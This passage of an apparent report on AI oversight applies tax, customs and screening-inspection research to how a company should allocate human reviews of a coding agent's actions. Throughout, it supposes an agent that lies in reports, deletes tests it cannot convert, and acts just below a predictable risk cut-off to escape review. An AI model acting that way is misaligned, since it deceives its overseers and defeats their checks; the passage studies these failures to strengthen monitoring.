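With 50 trials, the bandit found 3.5 times as many points as the uniform split. Its trials also happened to be cheaper, so it found 5.0 times as many points per dollar, counting only the cost of the simulated customer. A third of the scenarios never failed in the recorded trials. The uniform split used 34% of its 50 trials on them, while the bandit used 2.8%.

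Much of this gain didn't require Thompson sampling. A simpler rule usually picked the scenario where the observed failure rate multiplied by the points was highest, and occasionally picked one at random. With 50 trials, it reached 82% of the highest possible score, compared with 86% for the bandit. Ignoring the points and using only failure rates gave 66%. Knowing in advance which failures would be serious therefore helped more than refining the algorithm. Thompson sampling had a clearer advantage at 300 trials, where it reached 90% and the simpler rule reached 82%.

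The advantage shrank at 700 trials partly because there were only 824 recordings, and any method that uses 85% of them will find most of the failures. A live agent can run the same scenario any number of times, so the failures would not run out in this way.

But a live bandit could also keep finding the same failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's score counts every failed trial, even if the scenario has failed in the same way 20 times before, and they acknowledge that a higher score need not mean more varied failures. The coding company's trick repository, in which the agent lied in 35 of 100 runs, would be an excellent arm by this measure, but reviewers would learn little after the first few lies. The company could instead reward only the first example of each failure type, and use the Good-Turing estimate to predict which search is most likely to produce another type.

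Random audits would still do badly, since a thousand of them would find three or four failures on average, while a thousand reviews from an uncertainty queue would find 75 at the earlier success rate of 30 in 400. The company would need to reserve part of the budget for audits under this reward too, because a bandit stops sampling where it has found nothing. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials may be unexamined rather than safe.

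## Targeted and random inspection in tax and customs

Tax and customs authorities can inspect only a small share of returns or shipments. They mostly pick those that look suspicious, so much of what they know about fraud comes from cases they already suspected. A few authorities have audited random samples or inspected nearly everything for several years. Researchers can replay those records to see what a different selection rule would have caught or missed.

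### The square-root rule

In 2009 the computer scientist William Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asked how often security staff should pick each person for extra screening. Suppose exactly one of $N$ people is an offender, and person $i$ is the offender with probability $p_i$. At each check, staff pick person $i$ with probability $q_i$, and they keep no record of whom they have already checked. If person $i$ is the offender, reaching them takes $1/q_i$ checks on average, just as rolling a six takes six rolls on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives the expected number of checks:

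$$\mu = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Checking people in proportion to their risk gets no benefit from the risk scores. If $q_i = p_i$, every term in the sum is 1 and the total is $N$, the same as when everyone is picked equally often.

A small increase in $q_i$ reduces the sum at a rate of $p_i/q_i^2$. As with the review budget, this rate is the same for everyone at the best split, so

$$q_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}, \qquad \mu_{\min} = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\Big)^2.$$

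*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) gives a short proof that no other choice of $q_i$ does better.

For example, suppose one of 100 people is the offender, and ten of them share 90% of the probability. Each of the ten has a 9% chance of being the offender, and each of the other ninety has a 0.11% chance.

| How staff pick people | Share of checks on the ten | Average checks if the offender is one of the ten | Average checks if the offender is one of the ninety | Overall average |
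|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 90% | 11 | 900 | 100 |
| By the square root of risk | 50% | 20 | 180 | 36 |

Each of the ten high-risk people is 81 times as risky as each of the ninety low-risk people, but the square-root rule checks them only nine times as often. Checking in proportion to risk finds the offender quickly if they are one of the ten. If the offender is one of the ninety, though, staff keep screening the same ten innocent people.

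The square-root rule assumes accurate risk scores, but it tolerates errors in them fairly well. If the ten really shared only 50% of the probability and staff still used the old scores, they would need 100 checks on average under the rule, the same as with no scores at all. Proportional checking would need about 456.

### Memory, recognition and time limits

The answer changes if staff keep a record of past checks, because they can then check each person once, from the most to the least risky. This takes 10.5 checks on average in the example. Hoogstrate and Klaassen illustrate the difference with a ship carrying 5,000 containers, one of which holds something illegal. If customs officers can set all the containers on the dock before opening any, they should open them in order of risk. If they must decide about each container as it leaves the ship, they can't control the order and have to rely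 on probabilities.

A check may also fail to recognise the offender. If a check of person $i$ succeeds with probability $s_i$, the best rule becomes

$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\frac{p_i}{s_i}},$$

so people who are harder to recognise get more checks. If staff would recognise an offender among the ninety only a quarter of the time, the ninety should get two thirds of the checks instead of half.

The coding company does keep records, but a clean review seldom settles a question for good. Suppose one of 100 kinds of task triggers a hidden fault, with the same probabilities as in the example, and a review of the right kind of task reveals the fault half of the time. After $m_i$ clean reviews of task $i$, the chance that another review of it will find the fault is proportional to

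$$p_i(1-s_i)^{m_i}s_i.$$

The company should always review the task for which this is highest. It would therefore review each of the ten suspicious tasks seven times before turning to the other ninety.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen also point out that frequent flyers should have a lower chance of screening on each trip, because they pass the checkpoint more often. Similarly, if test runs and database deletions are equally likely to contain the fault, but the agent runs tests 100 times as often, each test run should have a hundredth of a deletion's chance of review.

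The square-root rule also assumes that the search can continue until it succeeds. Meng (2012) objects in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* that an airport has only one chance to stop someone carrying a bomb, so it should minimise the probability that the person gets through. In his example, staff can check 220 of 880 passengers. There is a 40% chance that the attacker is in a group of 40 passengers, a 50% chance that the attacker is among another 200, and a 10% chance that the attacker is among the other 640. Checking the 220 riskiest passengers lets the attacker through 15% of the time, compared with 33.75% under the square-root rule and 75% if staff choose at random.

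If the same offender passes through $L$ times, the probability of escaping every check is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-q_i)^L.$$

As $L$ grows, the best plan approaches checking everyone equally, because the few offenders still uncaught are mostly people staff rarely check. In Meng's example, random selection overtakes the square-root rule at the fifteenth pass.

The coding company has both kinds of problem. When reviewers must approve an action before the agent carries it out, they have only one chance to stop it, so they should review the most dangerous actions first. A flaw in the agent will show up repeatedly, so the company can spread its reviews more widely. Neither analysis fits the company exactly, because its agent makes 3,450 mistakes a week and Press assumes a single offender. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post that derives the rule step by step, extends it to several targets,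 but the sum then measures the average time to find each target, not the time to find the first one.

### Tax audits that also measure

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs operational audits on tax returns that look wrong, to recover money. In a separate programme, it audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, nearly line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It doesn't use the operational audits in that estimate. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to find out whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

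Henderson and colleagues replayed results from the random audit programme for 2006 to 2014. For each year, a method was given more than 10,000 returns, with 500 facts about each, and chose 600 to audit. The results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the method chose at random for the first two years. After each year's results arrived, it also had to estimate the average amount of under-reporting across all the returns. They ran every method 20 times, each time on a different 80% of the data.

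The simplest method, *greedy selection*, predicts how much money each audit would recover and takes the 600 highest predictions. It then averages its predictions over all returns to estimate under-reporting. Henderson and colleagues' own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling* (ABS), gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit while keeping some chance for the rest:

1. A model predicts the amount $\hat r$ that an audit of each return would recover. The program can take a few of the highest predictions for certain.
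2. It converts each of the other predictions into a weight between 0 and 1, for example with $\rho = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha(\hat r-\kappa)})$, where $\kappa$ is the 600th-highest prediction.
3. It groups returns with similar weights into strata.
4. For each remaining audit, it draws a stratum with probability proportional to the stratum's average weight, then picks a return from that stratum at random.
5. When the results arrive, it estimates average under-reporting with Horvitz-Thompson weights, and retrains the model.

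The setting $\alpha$ determines how strongly the program favours risky returns. If one return is predicted 2 units above the cut-off $\kappa$ and another 2 units below, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which makes selection close to random. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 moves the weights to almost exactly 1 and 0, so selection is close to greedy. The program can also guarantee each stratum a minimum chance of selection, which Henderson and colleagues call trimming.

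If the coding company used ABS, it might sort its actions into 900,000 low-risk, 90,000 medium-risk and 10,000 high-risk actions, with average weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The low-risk group would get about 100 reviews, the medium-risk group 300 and the high-risk group 600. Each failure found in the low-risk group would then count as 9,000 failures, compared with 300 in the medium-risk group and about 17 in the high-risk group. Guaranteeing the low-risk group 20% of the reviews would reduce the 9,000 to 4,500.

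The table shows the results for the tax returns. Average error is the bias across the 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation of the error from run to run.

| Method | Money recovered | Average error | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
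| ABS, set for revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, set for lower spread | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection recovered more than three times as much money as random selection, but its model was trained mostly on returns it had already flagged as suspicious, and its estimate for the whole population was badly biased. Making 10% of the audits random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. The loss of revenue was small and may not be real, since the confidence intervals for all methods except fully random selection overlap.

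Those 60 random audits a year were far too few to give a good estimate by themselves, as the spread of 37.4% shows. They helped mainly by correcting the model. A company that can do only a few random reviews may get more from using them as training data than as a separate sample, if it can accept some remaining bias.

ABS removed nearly all the bias, but any single estimate could be far from the truth. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 31% for ABS with the revenue setting, 19% for greedy selection, and 10% with the 10% random share and the model. ABS does better over longer periods because its independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging nine of its estimates would reduce the typical error to about 10%, whereas greedy selection's 16.4% bias would remain however many years the agency averaged. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without guarantees unacceptable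 for many public uses. They suggest using a model to reduce the spread of ABS estimates, much as prediction-powered inference uses an AI judge.

Another method added a bonus for uncertainty, favouring returns on which the model's decision trees disagreed. It selected more people with high incomes for audit than greedy selection did, but recovered no more money. Audit results vary more at high incomes, so much of the disagreement was probably noise that further audits could not remove. The coding company's entropy score has the same fault when it picks instructions on which reviewers will always differ.

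Greedy selection raised high revenue in tax audits, but it may not work as well for the coding company. Tax returns change from year to year, and the predictions were poor enough that greedy selection audited many ordinary returns by accident, which gave it some of the benefits of exploration. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. Their program audited about 6% of returns, whereas the coding company reviews 0.1% of actions.

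### Customs fraud that changes over time

Greedy selection can fail at catching fraud too. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) found this in a simulation using import records from three African countries. The customs offices had inspected nearly every shipment, so the records show which ones were fraudulent. The simulated program started with one month of records. Every week it ranked the new shipments, inspected some of them and retrained on the results. The share it inspected fell from 100% to 10% over the first weeks and then stayed there.

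The table shows the extra duty collected as a percentage of the most that any choice of inspections could have collected. Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data.

| Data | Most suspicious only | Mixed with random shipments | Mixed with uncertain, varied shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Country N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Country T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
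| Artificial | 30.3% | 29.1% | 29.2% |

In country T, where trade was changing quickly, pure targeting collapsed. Two countries had been the main suppliers of one type of goods, for example, but from 2017 a third took over. A program that inspects only the shipments it scores as suspicious gets no labels for new patterns, so it keeps inspecting the old ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Assigning one inspection in ten at random was enough to prevent the collapse.

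The mixture with uncertain shipments used a more elaborate method. It favoured shipments about which the model was unsure and from which it expected high duties, and it spread its choices across different kinds of shipment. It did less than one percentage point better than random exploration in country T and slightly worse in M and N. In these tests, inspecting something outside the model's suspicions mattered much more than how the program chose it. (Without any targeting, the more elaborate method collected roughly two to five times as much as random inspection in the three countries, so it was finding something useful there, but it did only slightly better on the artificial data.)

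Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, looked for the best share of random inspections. They added a fourth country, C, and used a different fraud model. At the end of the period, the best share was 10% in T, 20% in C and zero in M and N. In C, pure targeting had worked best until 2018, when trade there began to shift.

Nobody knows the best share of random inspections in advance, so Mai and colleagues designed ADAPT, which adjusts the share every week. ADAPT measures *concept drift*, or how far new data differ from old, by comparing the embeddings of this week's shipments with those of the previous four weeks. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. ADAPT considers only shares within 25 percentage points of the score, so a score of 0.3 allows shares from 5% to 55%. A bandit algorithm chooses among these shares, in steps of 5 points,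 according to how well each has worked before.

The next table gives the duty collected over the whole period, again as a percentage of the maximum. The "best fixed share" is the one that worked best in the last six months.

| Country | Best fixed share | Pure targeting | With best fixed share | ADAPT | Drift score only | Bandit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10% | 14% | 44% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
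| C | 20% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| M | 0% | 62% | 62% | 56% | 47% | 35% |
| N | 0% | 74% | 74% | 71% | 71% | 48% |

ADAPT avoided the disaster in country T but lost some revenue in M and N, where exploration wasn't necessary. Most of its success came from the drift score. The bandit on its own did worse than pure targeting in three of the four countries, presumably because it had 21 shares to try and only one noisy result a week. However, the bandit helped considerably in country M when the drift score narrowed its choices.

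The benefit was clearest for importers that had not appeared before. In country T, pure targeting collected 1.1% of the duty available from new importers and ADAPT collected 13.2%. In country C after 2018, the figures were 34.6% and 39.5%.

The coding company could calculate a drift score without using any reviews, because the score needs no labels. If the agent started working on firmware, or a new version began to write differently, the score would rise and the company could shift reviews to novel and random cases. But the score can't detect a change in what is true about cases that look familiar. If a new version's reports contained more lies but read exactly like the old ones, the embeddings would stay the same while the failure rate rose.

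### Learning the wrong pattern from targeted checks

Targeted checks can mislead a model even when nothing changes. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show this for insurers that investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. In their simulation, each claim has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1, and the probability of fraud is

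$$P(\text{fraud}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2)}}.$$

The true values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both 1, but the insurer starts with estimates of 2 and 1. It then carries out 1,000 investigations and updates its estimates after each one.

Since both estimates are positive, the most suspicious claim is always the one with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the insurer investigates only that kind. The results depend only on $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, so the insurer learns that the sum is 2 but not how much each feature contributes. The estimates start at 2 and 1, with equal doubt about each, so they should settle near 1.5 and 0.5. In all 50 simulation runs, the insurer investigated only this kind of claim, and on average its estimates settled on wrong values.

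The insurer would have no reason to suspect a problem, because it correctly predicts an 88% chance of fraud for the claims it investigates. With estimates of 1.5 and 0.5, however, it predicts 82% for a claim with only the first feature and 62% for a claim with only the second, when the true figure for both is 73%. The insurer could discover these errors only by investigating some other kind of claim. Similarly, the coding company's monitors could look accurate on every case in the targeted queue while misjudging cases that never enter it.

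Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims at random, with probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. In the same simulation, this recovered the true values. They conjecture that learning succeeds whenever the investigated claims vary enough to separate the effects of the features. Their examples assume that the insurer has the right formula and only has to learn the numbers in it. The formula in a real fraud model or AI monitor will be somewhat wrong, which makes varied checks more important.

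The method was also compared with Thompson sampling, which divided claims into 50 groups and learned a separate fraud rate for each. Thompson sampling soon learned the high rates but was slow to learn the low ones, because it seldom returned to groups that looked safe. Proportional selection is therefore good for learning fraud rates here, although it is a poor way to find a single offender.

### Inspected parties who adapt

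Taxpayers and smugglers can learn how inspectors choose what to inspect. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, at first to help the United States and the Soviet Union verify arms-control agreements. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the basic *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice.

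The other player will break the rule if the inspector never inspects, but will comply if the inspector always does, and the inspections then waste money. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both players do best by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

Let $l$ be the profit from a violation that goes undetected, $f$ the fine, $c$ the cost of an inspection and $\lambda$ the chance that an inspection detects a violation. If the inspector inspects with probability $q$, a violation brings an average gain of

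$$(1-\lambda q)\,l - \lambda q f.$$

Breaking the rule stops paying when this reaches zero, at

$$q^* = \frac{l}{\lambda(l+f)}.$$

A similar calculation for the inspector, who avoids the loss $l$ and collects the fine $f$ with each detection, gives the equilibrium rate of violations:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{\lambda(l+f)}.$$

If breaking the rule earns a profit of 2, the fine is 8, and an inspection costs 1 and catches a violation 50% of the time, the inspector should check 40% of the time, and the other player will break the rule 20% of the time.

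An average inspection rate of 40% doesn't deter the other player if they can predict which cases the inspector will check. Suppose the coding company reviews the 1,000 actions with the highest risk scores and the agent can predict those scores. The agent could then take any action that scores just below the cut-off without review. Kim and colleagues similarly worried that importers could reverse-engineer a fraud model. Their elaborate exploration method switches to random inspections when the model's recent performance falls too low, which could be a sign of manipulation.

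Random reviews remove this certainty, but a small number of them provides little deterrence. If the company draws 300 reviews from a million actions, each action has a 0.03% chance of review. Under the formula, even with perfect reviewers, this would deter a violation only if the agent's loss from being caught were more than 3,300 times its gain. Random reviews are more effective against frequent misconduct than against a single violation. An agent that broke the rules 1,000 times in a week would have about a 26% chance of having at least one violation reviewed.

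Random checks deter much more when the company concentrates them on actions that could do serious harm. If it reviewed 100 of the week's 500 production-database deletions, chosen at random, each deletion would have a 20% chance of review. A penalty of four times the gain would then be enough to deter.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues also describe work by Avenhaus and Kilgour on one inspector who watches two parties. If each extra hour of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before, the inspector should divide the time between the two. If each extra hour adds more, the inspector should spend all the time on one party, chosen at random so that neither knows it is safe. Apart from the random choice, this is the earlier rule about diminishing and increasing returns.

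An inspection game can describe players who don't understand it. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, people in a large population copy whoever seems to be doing better, so violations spread whenever violators earn more than people who comply. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect on an AI agent. If false reports earn reward and reviewers seldom catch them, training makes the agent more likely to make them, even if it never reasons about inspections.

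### Applying the results to AI oversight

An AI monitor that trains only on cases it flagged has the same blind spots as a customs model that trains only on shipments it flagged. Inspecting a small random share of cases corrects both, because it includes cases the model would not have selected. Changes in trade also resemble changes in an agent's users, tools and model versions.

The percentages are much harder to transfer. In country T, a 10% inspection rate meant about 1,600 inspections a week. If a tenth of those were used on randomly chosen shipments, they would include about 13 fraudulent ones, since 8.2% of all shipments were fraudulent. If a tenth of the coding company's 1,000 reviews were random, they would include one failure about every three weeks. With a 10% random share, a customs model might therefore learn about new kinds of fraud within weeks, while the company's monitors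 might take years to learn about new kinds of failure.

The historical replays also don't measure deterrence, because the importers and taxpayers had already acted and couldn't respond to a selection rule that researchers invented later. A real customs office that announced a 10% random share might find less fraud because importers behaved better, or because they found another way around the checks. The evidence here on how people adapt to selection rules is theoretical.

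Penalties also work differently for AI agents. A taxpayer who is fined loses money and may behave better to avoid another fine. An AI agent has no money to lose, so the closest equivalent is retraining on the violations that reviewers catch. This might teach the agent to follow the rule, or only to avoid the kinds of violation that reviewers notice. The value of $f$ in the inspection game is therefore unclear for an AI agent, and so is the inspection rate that would deter it.

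In some ways the coding company has an easier task than a tax authority. Audits burden honest people, and more than half of the random audits in the IRS data found less than $200. Reviewing an agent's harmless action takes only the reviewer's time. The company can also keep a complete record of past reviews, run the same task repeatedly and test a suspicious action in a copy of the repository, so it seldom has to search without memory as Press's airport staff do.

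Taxpayers also make separate decisions, while every copy of an AI agent runs on the same model. When the company finds one false report about a deleted test, it can check every copy for the same behaviour and may be able to fix them all at once. But if training teaches the model to avoid being flagged by the monitors, every copy changes at the same time, and the targeted queue could stop finding that kind of failure within a week.

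## Reviewer fatigue, skill and cost

The inspection game allows for inspections that miss a violation, but most of the calculations so far assume that the coding company's 1,000 weekly reviews are equally long and always right. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, and some reviews take longer than others. A reviewer can approve a renamed variable in half a minute, but judging the firmware edit may take much longer and require a colleague who knows the scanner. If the average review takes three minutes, the company has 50 hours of reviewer time to divide each week.

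### Value per minute

Let $t_k$ be the minutes that one query of kind $k$ takes and $r_k$ the chance that the reviewer's verdict is correct. If a wrong verdict is worth nothing, the last review adds $r_k V_k'(n_k)$ on average, and the allocation rule becomes

$$\frac{r_k V_k'(n_k)}{t_k} = \lambda \quad \text{for every strategy that receives queries.}$$

This is value per minute multiplied by the chance of a correct verdict. With the square-root returns used earlier, $V_k = a_k\sqrt{n_k}$, it gives

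$$n_k \propto \left(\frac{a_k r_k}{t_k}\right)^2.$$

The table keeps the earlier values of $a_k$ and adds invented figures for time and accuracy.

| Kind of query | $a_k$ | Minutes each | Chance of correct verdict | Reviews if all are equal | Reviews in 3,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 4 | 4 | 80% | 640 | 544 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 6 | 90% | 160 | 76 |
| Novelty | 2 | 8 | 60% | 160 | 19 |
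| Typical | 1 | 1 | 50% | 40 | 212 |

The earlier split would take about 81 hours at these speeds. With 50 hours available, novelty-seeking queries fall from 160 to 19, and typical-case queries rise from 40 to 212. Review time affects the split more here than in Neyman allocation, where the number of reviews is inversely proportional to only the square root of the time each review takes.

The 50% for typical cases is the chance that a reviewer recognises a failure when there is one. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure, because only 0.345% of the agent's actions fail. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right more than 99.6% of the time and would never find a failure.

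A wrong verdict can also be worse than no verdict, because the monitors will learn from it. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a correct one does good, $2r_k - 1$ should replace $r_k$. A novelty-seeking query with a 60% chance of a correct verdict then keeps only a fifth of its nominal value. When reviewers can't make sense of a case, as with some of ReQueST's unrealistic clips, the query wastes their time.

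Better tools can make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helped people check whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded. Accuracy rose by 6.0% and review time fell by more than 25%, so reviewers reached about 41% more correct verdicts per minute. The gains varied by requirement. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, but the time saved in checking who owned the debt was not statistically significant.

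Reviewers sometimes disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk, and more time with the case won't settle that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers who each judged 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87. Human reviewers might differ more or less than these simulated ones. When reviewers disagree over risk, the company can't calculate $r_k$ until it has decided which verdict it wants.

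### How developers review agents' work

Interviews with people who oversee coding agents help explain why some verdicts are slow or wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 16 of whom used agents several times a week. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do, drafting plans with it and breaking the work into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent work, perhaps because the pieces were small, and relied mostly on reviewing the result.

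Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. With two corrections, a ten-minute review could therefore take half an hour.

To save time, the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and output for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit".

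These shortcuts would fail on some of the coding company's most important cases. If the agent deletes the one test it can't convert, all the remaining tests pass, so the test results don't reveal the deletion. If a web developer reviews the firmware edit and just trusts the agent, the review adds no information beyond the monitors' output. A novelty-seeking query is worth much more when the company can send it to someone with the right expertise, even if that person's time costs more.

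Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the developers missed, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company. A medical experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a rough figure. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. They noticed missing information about as often as false statements, whereas AI judges in a separate test on clinical notes were particularly poor at noticing what was missing. The tasks differed, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that human review may be especially useful where the likely failure is an omission, such as a missing test.

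### Missing rare failures

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each target is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. After practice with feedback, the students worked without it. One group saw mostly blocks in which 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the researchers told them this rate in advance. On average, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells in those blocks.

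Asking more people made this worse. If each reviewer has probability $p$ of recognising a failure, and they err independently, a majority of three recognises it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is less than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.4$, the majority catches 35% of failures, while a single reviewer catches 40%. If one vote were enough to raise an alarm, three reviewers would catch 78%, but they would also raise more false alarms. The students' majority votes followed the same pattern, with more misses as the number of voters grew from one to seven.

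Trained professionals also miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists have missed as many as 30% of them and baggage screeners as many as 95%. Targets are about as rare in breast screening as they are for the coding company. Screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports, and the company's agent fails 3.45 times in every 1,000 actions.

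People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, set a higher bar for calling something a target, or develop a habit of pressing the "nothing here" button. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to attention drifting from the task.

Missed failures are a serious problem for random audits, where failures are rare. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random actions in a week will approve nearly all of them and see three or four failures on average. With perfect reviewers, the company would find no failures in about 3% of weeks. If reviewers missed half of the failures, it would find none in about 18%, and a manager could easily mistake those weeks for evidence of safety. The cheapest queries to review may therefore be the ones where reviewers are most likely to miss a failure.

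The company could shuffle the queues together and hide where each case came from. If it mixed 300 random actions with 700 doubtful ones, 7.5% of which are failures, reviewers would see a failure in about 5% of cases instead of 0.35%. Nobody seems to have tested this on code review. Most of the evidence comes from people looking at pictures, and reading a transcript requires more reasoning, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

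### Long sessions and too many alerts

Reviewers may also get worse during a session, which psychologists call a *vigilance decrement*. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) define it as a fall in sensitivity (people catch fewer targets) or a rise in specificity (they raise fewer false alarms) with time on the task.

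*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a large trial in British breast screening, describes how a decline in readers' performance during a batch could undermine double-checking. Two specialists examine every woman's mammograms in batches of 30 to 50, typically without a break and at about two women a minute. If both read a batch in the same order, any decline affects both readings of the same women's mammograms. The trial's designers proposed giving the two readers different orders. The coding company could do this for free, but it would help only if its reviewers' performance does decline.

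Findings from classic vigilance experiments, such as those on radar operators, may not apply to people reviewing mammograms or transcripts. The experiments use signals that soon disappear, but a mammogram or transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a moment's inattention need not cause a miss.

Turan used a simulation to ask how many actions an agent should refer to a tiring reviewer. The 125 actions included 83 that Turan had labelled as needing approval or as too dangerous to allow. A scoring program rated each action's risk from 0 to 100 and referred those above a threshold. After $\ell$ reviews, the simulated reviewer caught a dangerous action with probability

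$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\,\ell - C)\big),$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review and stays at 20% from the 65th.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
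| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, referring every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when the program refers only 64% of actions. These figures depend on an assumed fatigue curve and don't show how real reviewers perform. Turan chose the curve without fitting it to data on reviewers and notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

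The result also depends on the order of the queue. In this model, an extra referral does harm only when it comes before a dangerous action and tires the reviewer. If the reviewer handled the riskiest actions first, extra referrals would go to the end of the queue, where even a 20% chance of catching something is better than none. The coding company can sort its weekly audits this way, but not approvals that arrive throughout the day, so a limit on referrals makes more sense for approvals.

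### Planted cases

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, such as making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. One method that has worked is to add cases with known targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. Many airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor the screeners.

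Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes. In their first experiment, 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback raised the detection rate on the real displays without significantly increasing false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os.

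Eye tracking suggested why. With planted cases, the detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, although students inspected about as many items as before. They looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly planted target. For the coding company, planting false reports about deleted tests would probably help reviewers notice more such reports, but not a new kind of firmware fault. This also limits what shuffling the queues can achieve, because reviewers who see doubtful deletions may learn to look only for those.

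Planted cases also use up reviews. In the eye-tracking experiment, they made up a quarter of all displays. If the company planted that many and got the same improvement, its reviewers would catch 75.6% of the failures in 750 real cases instead of 68.0% of those in 1,000, which is about 17% fewer failures in total. To find at least as many failures as it would without planted cases, the company would need the same improvement with planted cases taking up no more than about 10% of reviews.

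Planted failures can also measure how much reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted failures, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points, and the company can divide its estimated failure rate by 0.6 to correct for the misses. The correction works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting failures is also not always the best use of extra review time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every case.

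Epping and colleagues tested planted cases with 290 users of a medical labelling app. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers and gave feedback, and the share of those that were cancerous was either 20% or 50%. The higher share reduced misses but increased false alarms. Some groups answered yes or no, while others gave a probability, $p$, which the researchers could then correct with

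$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta.$$

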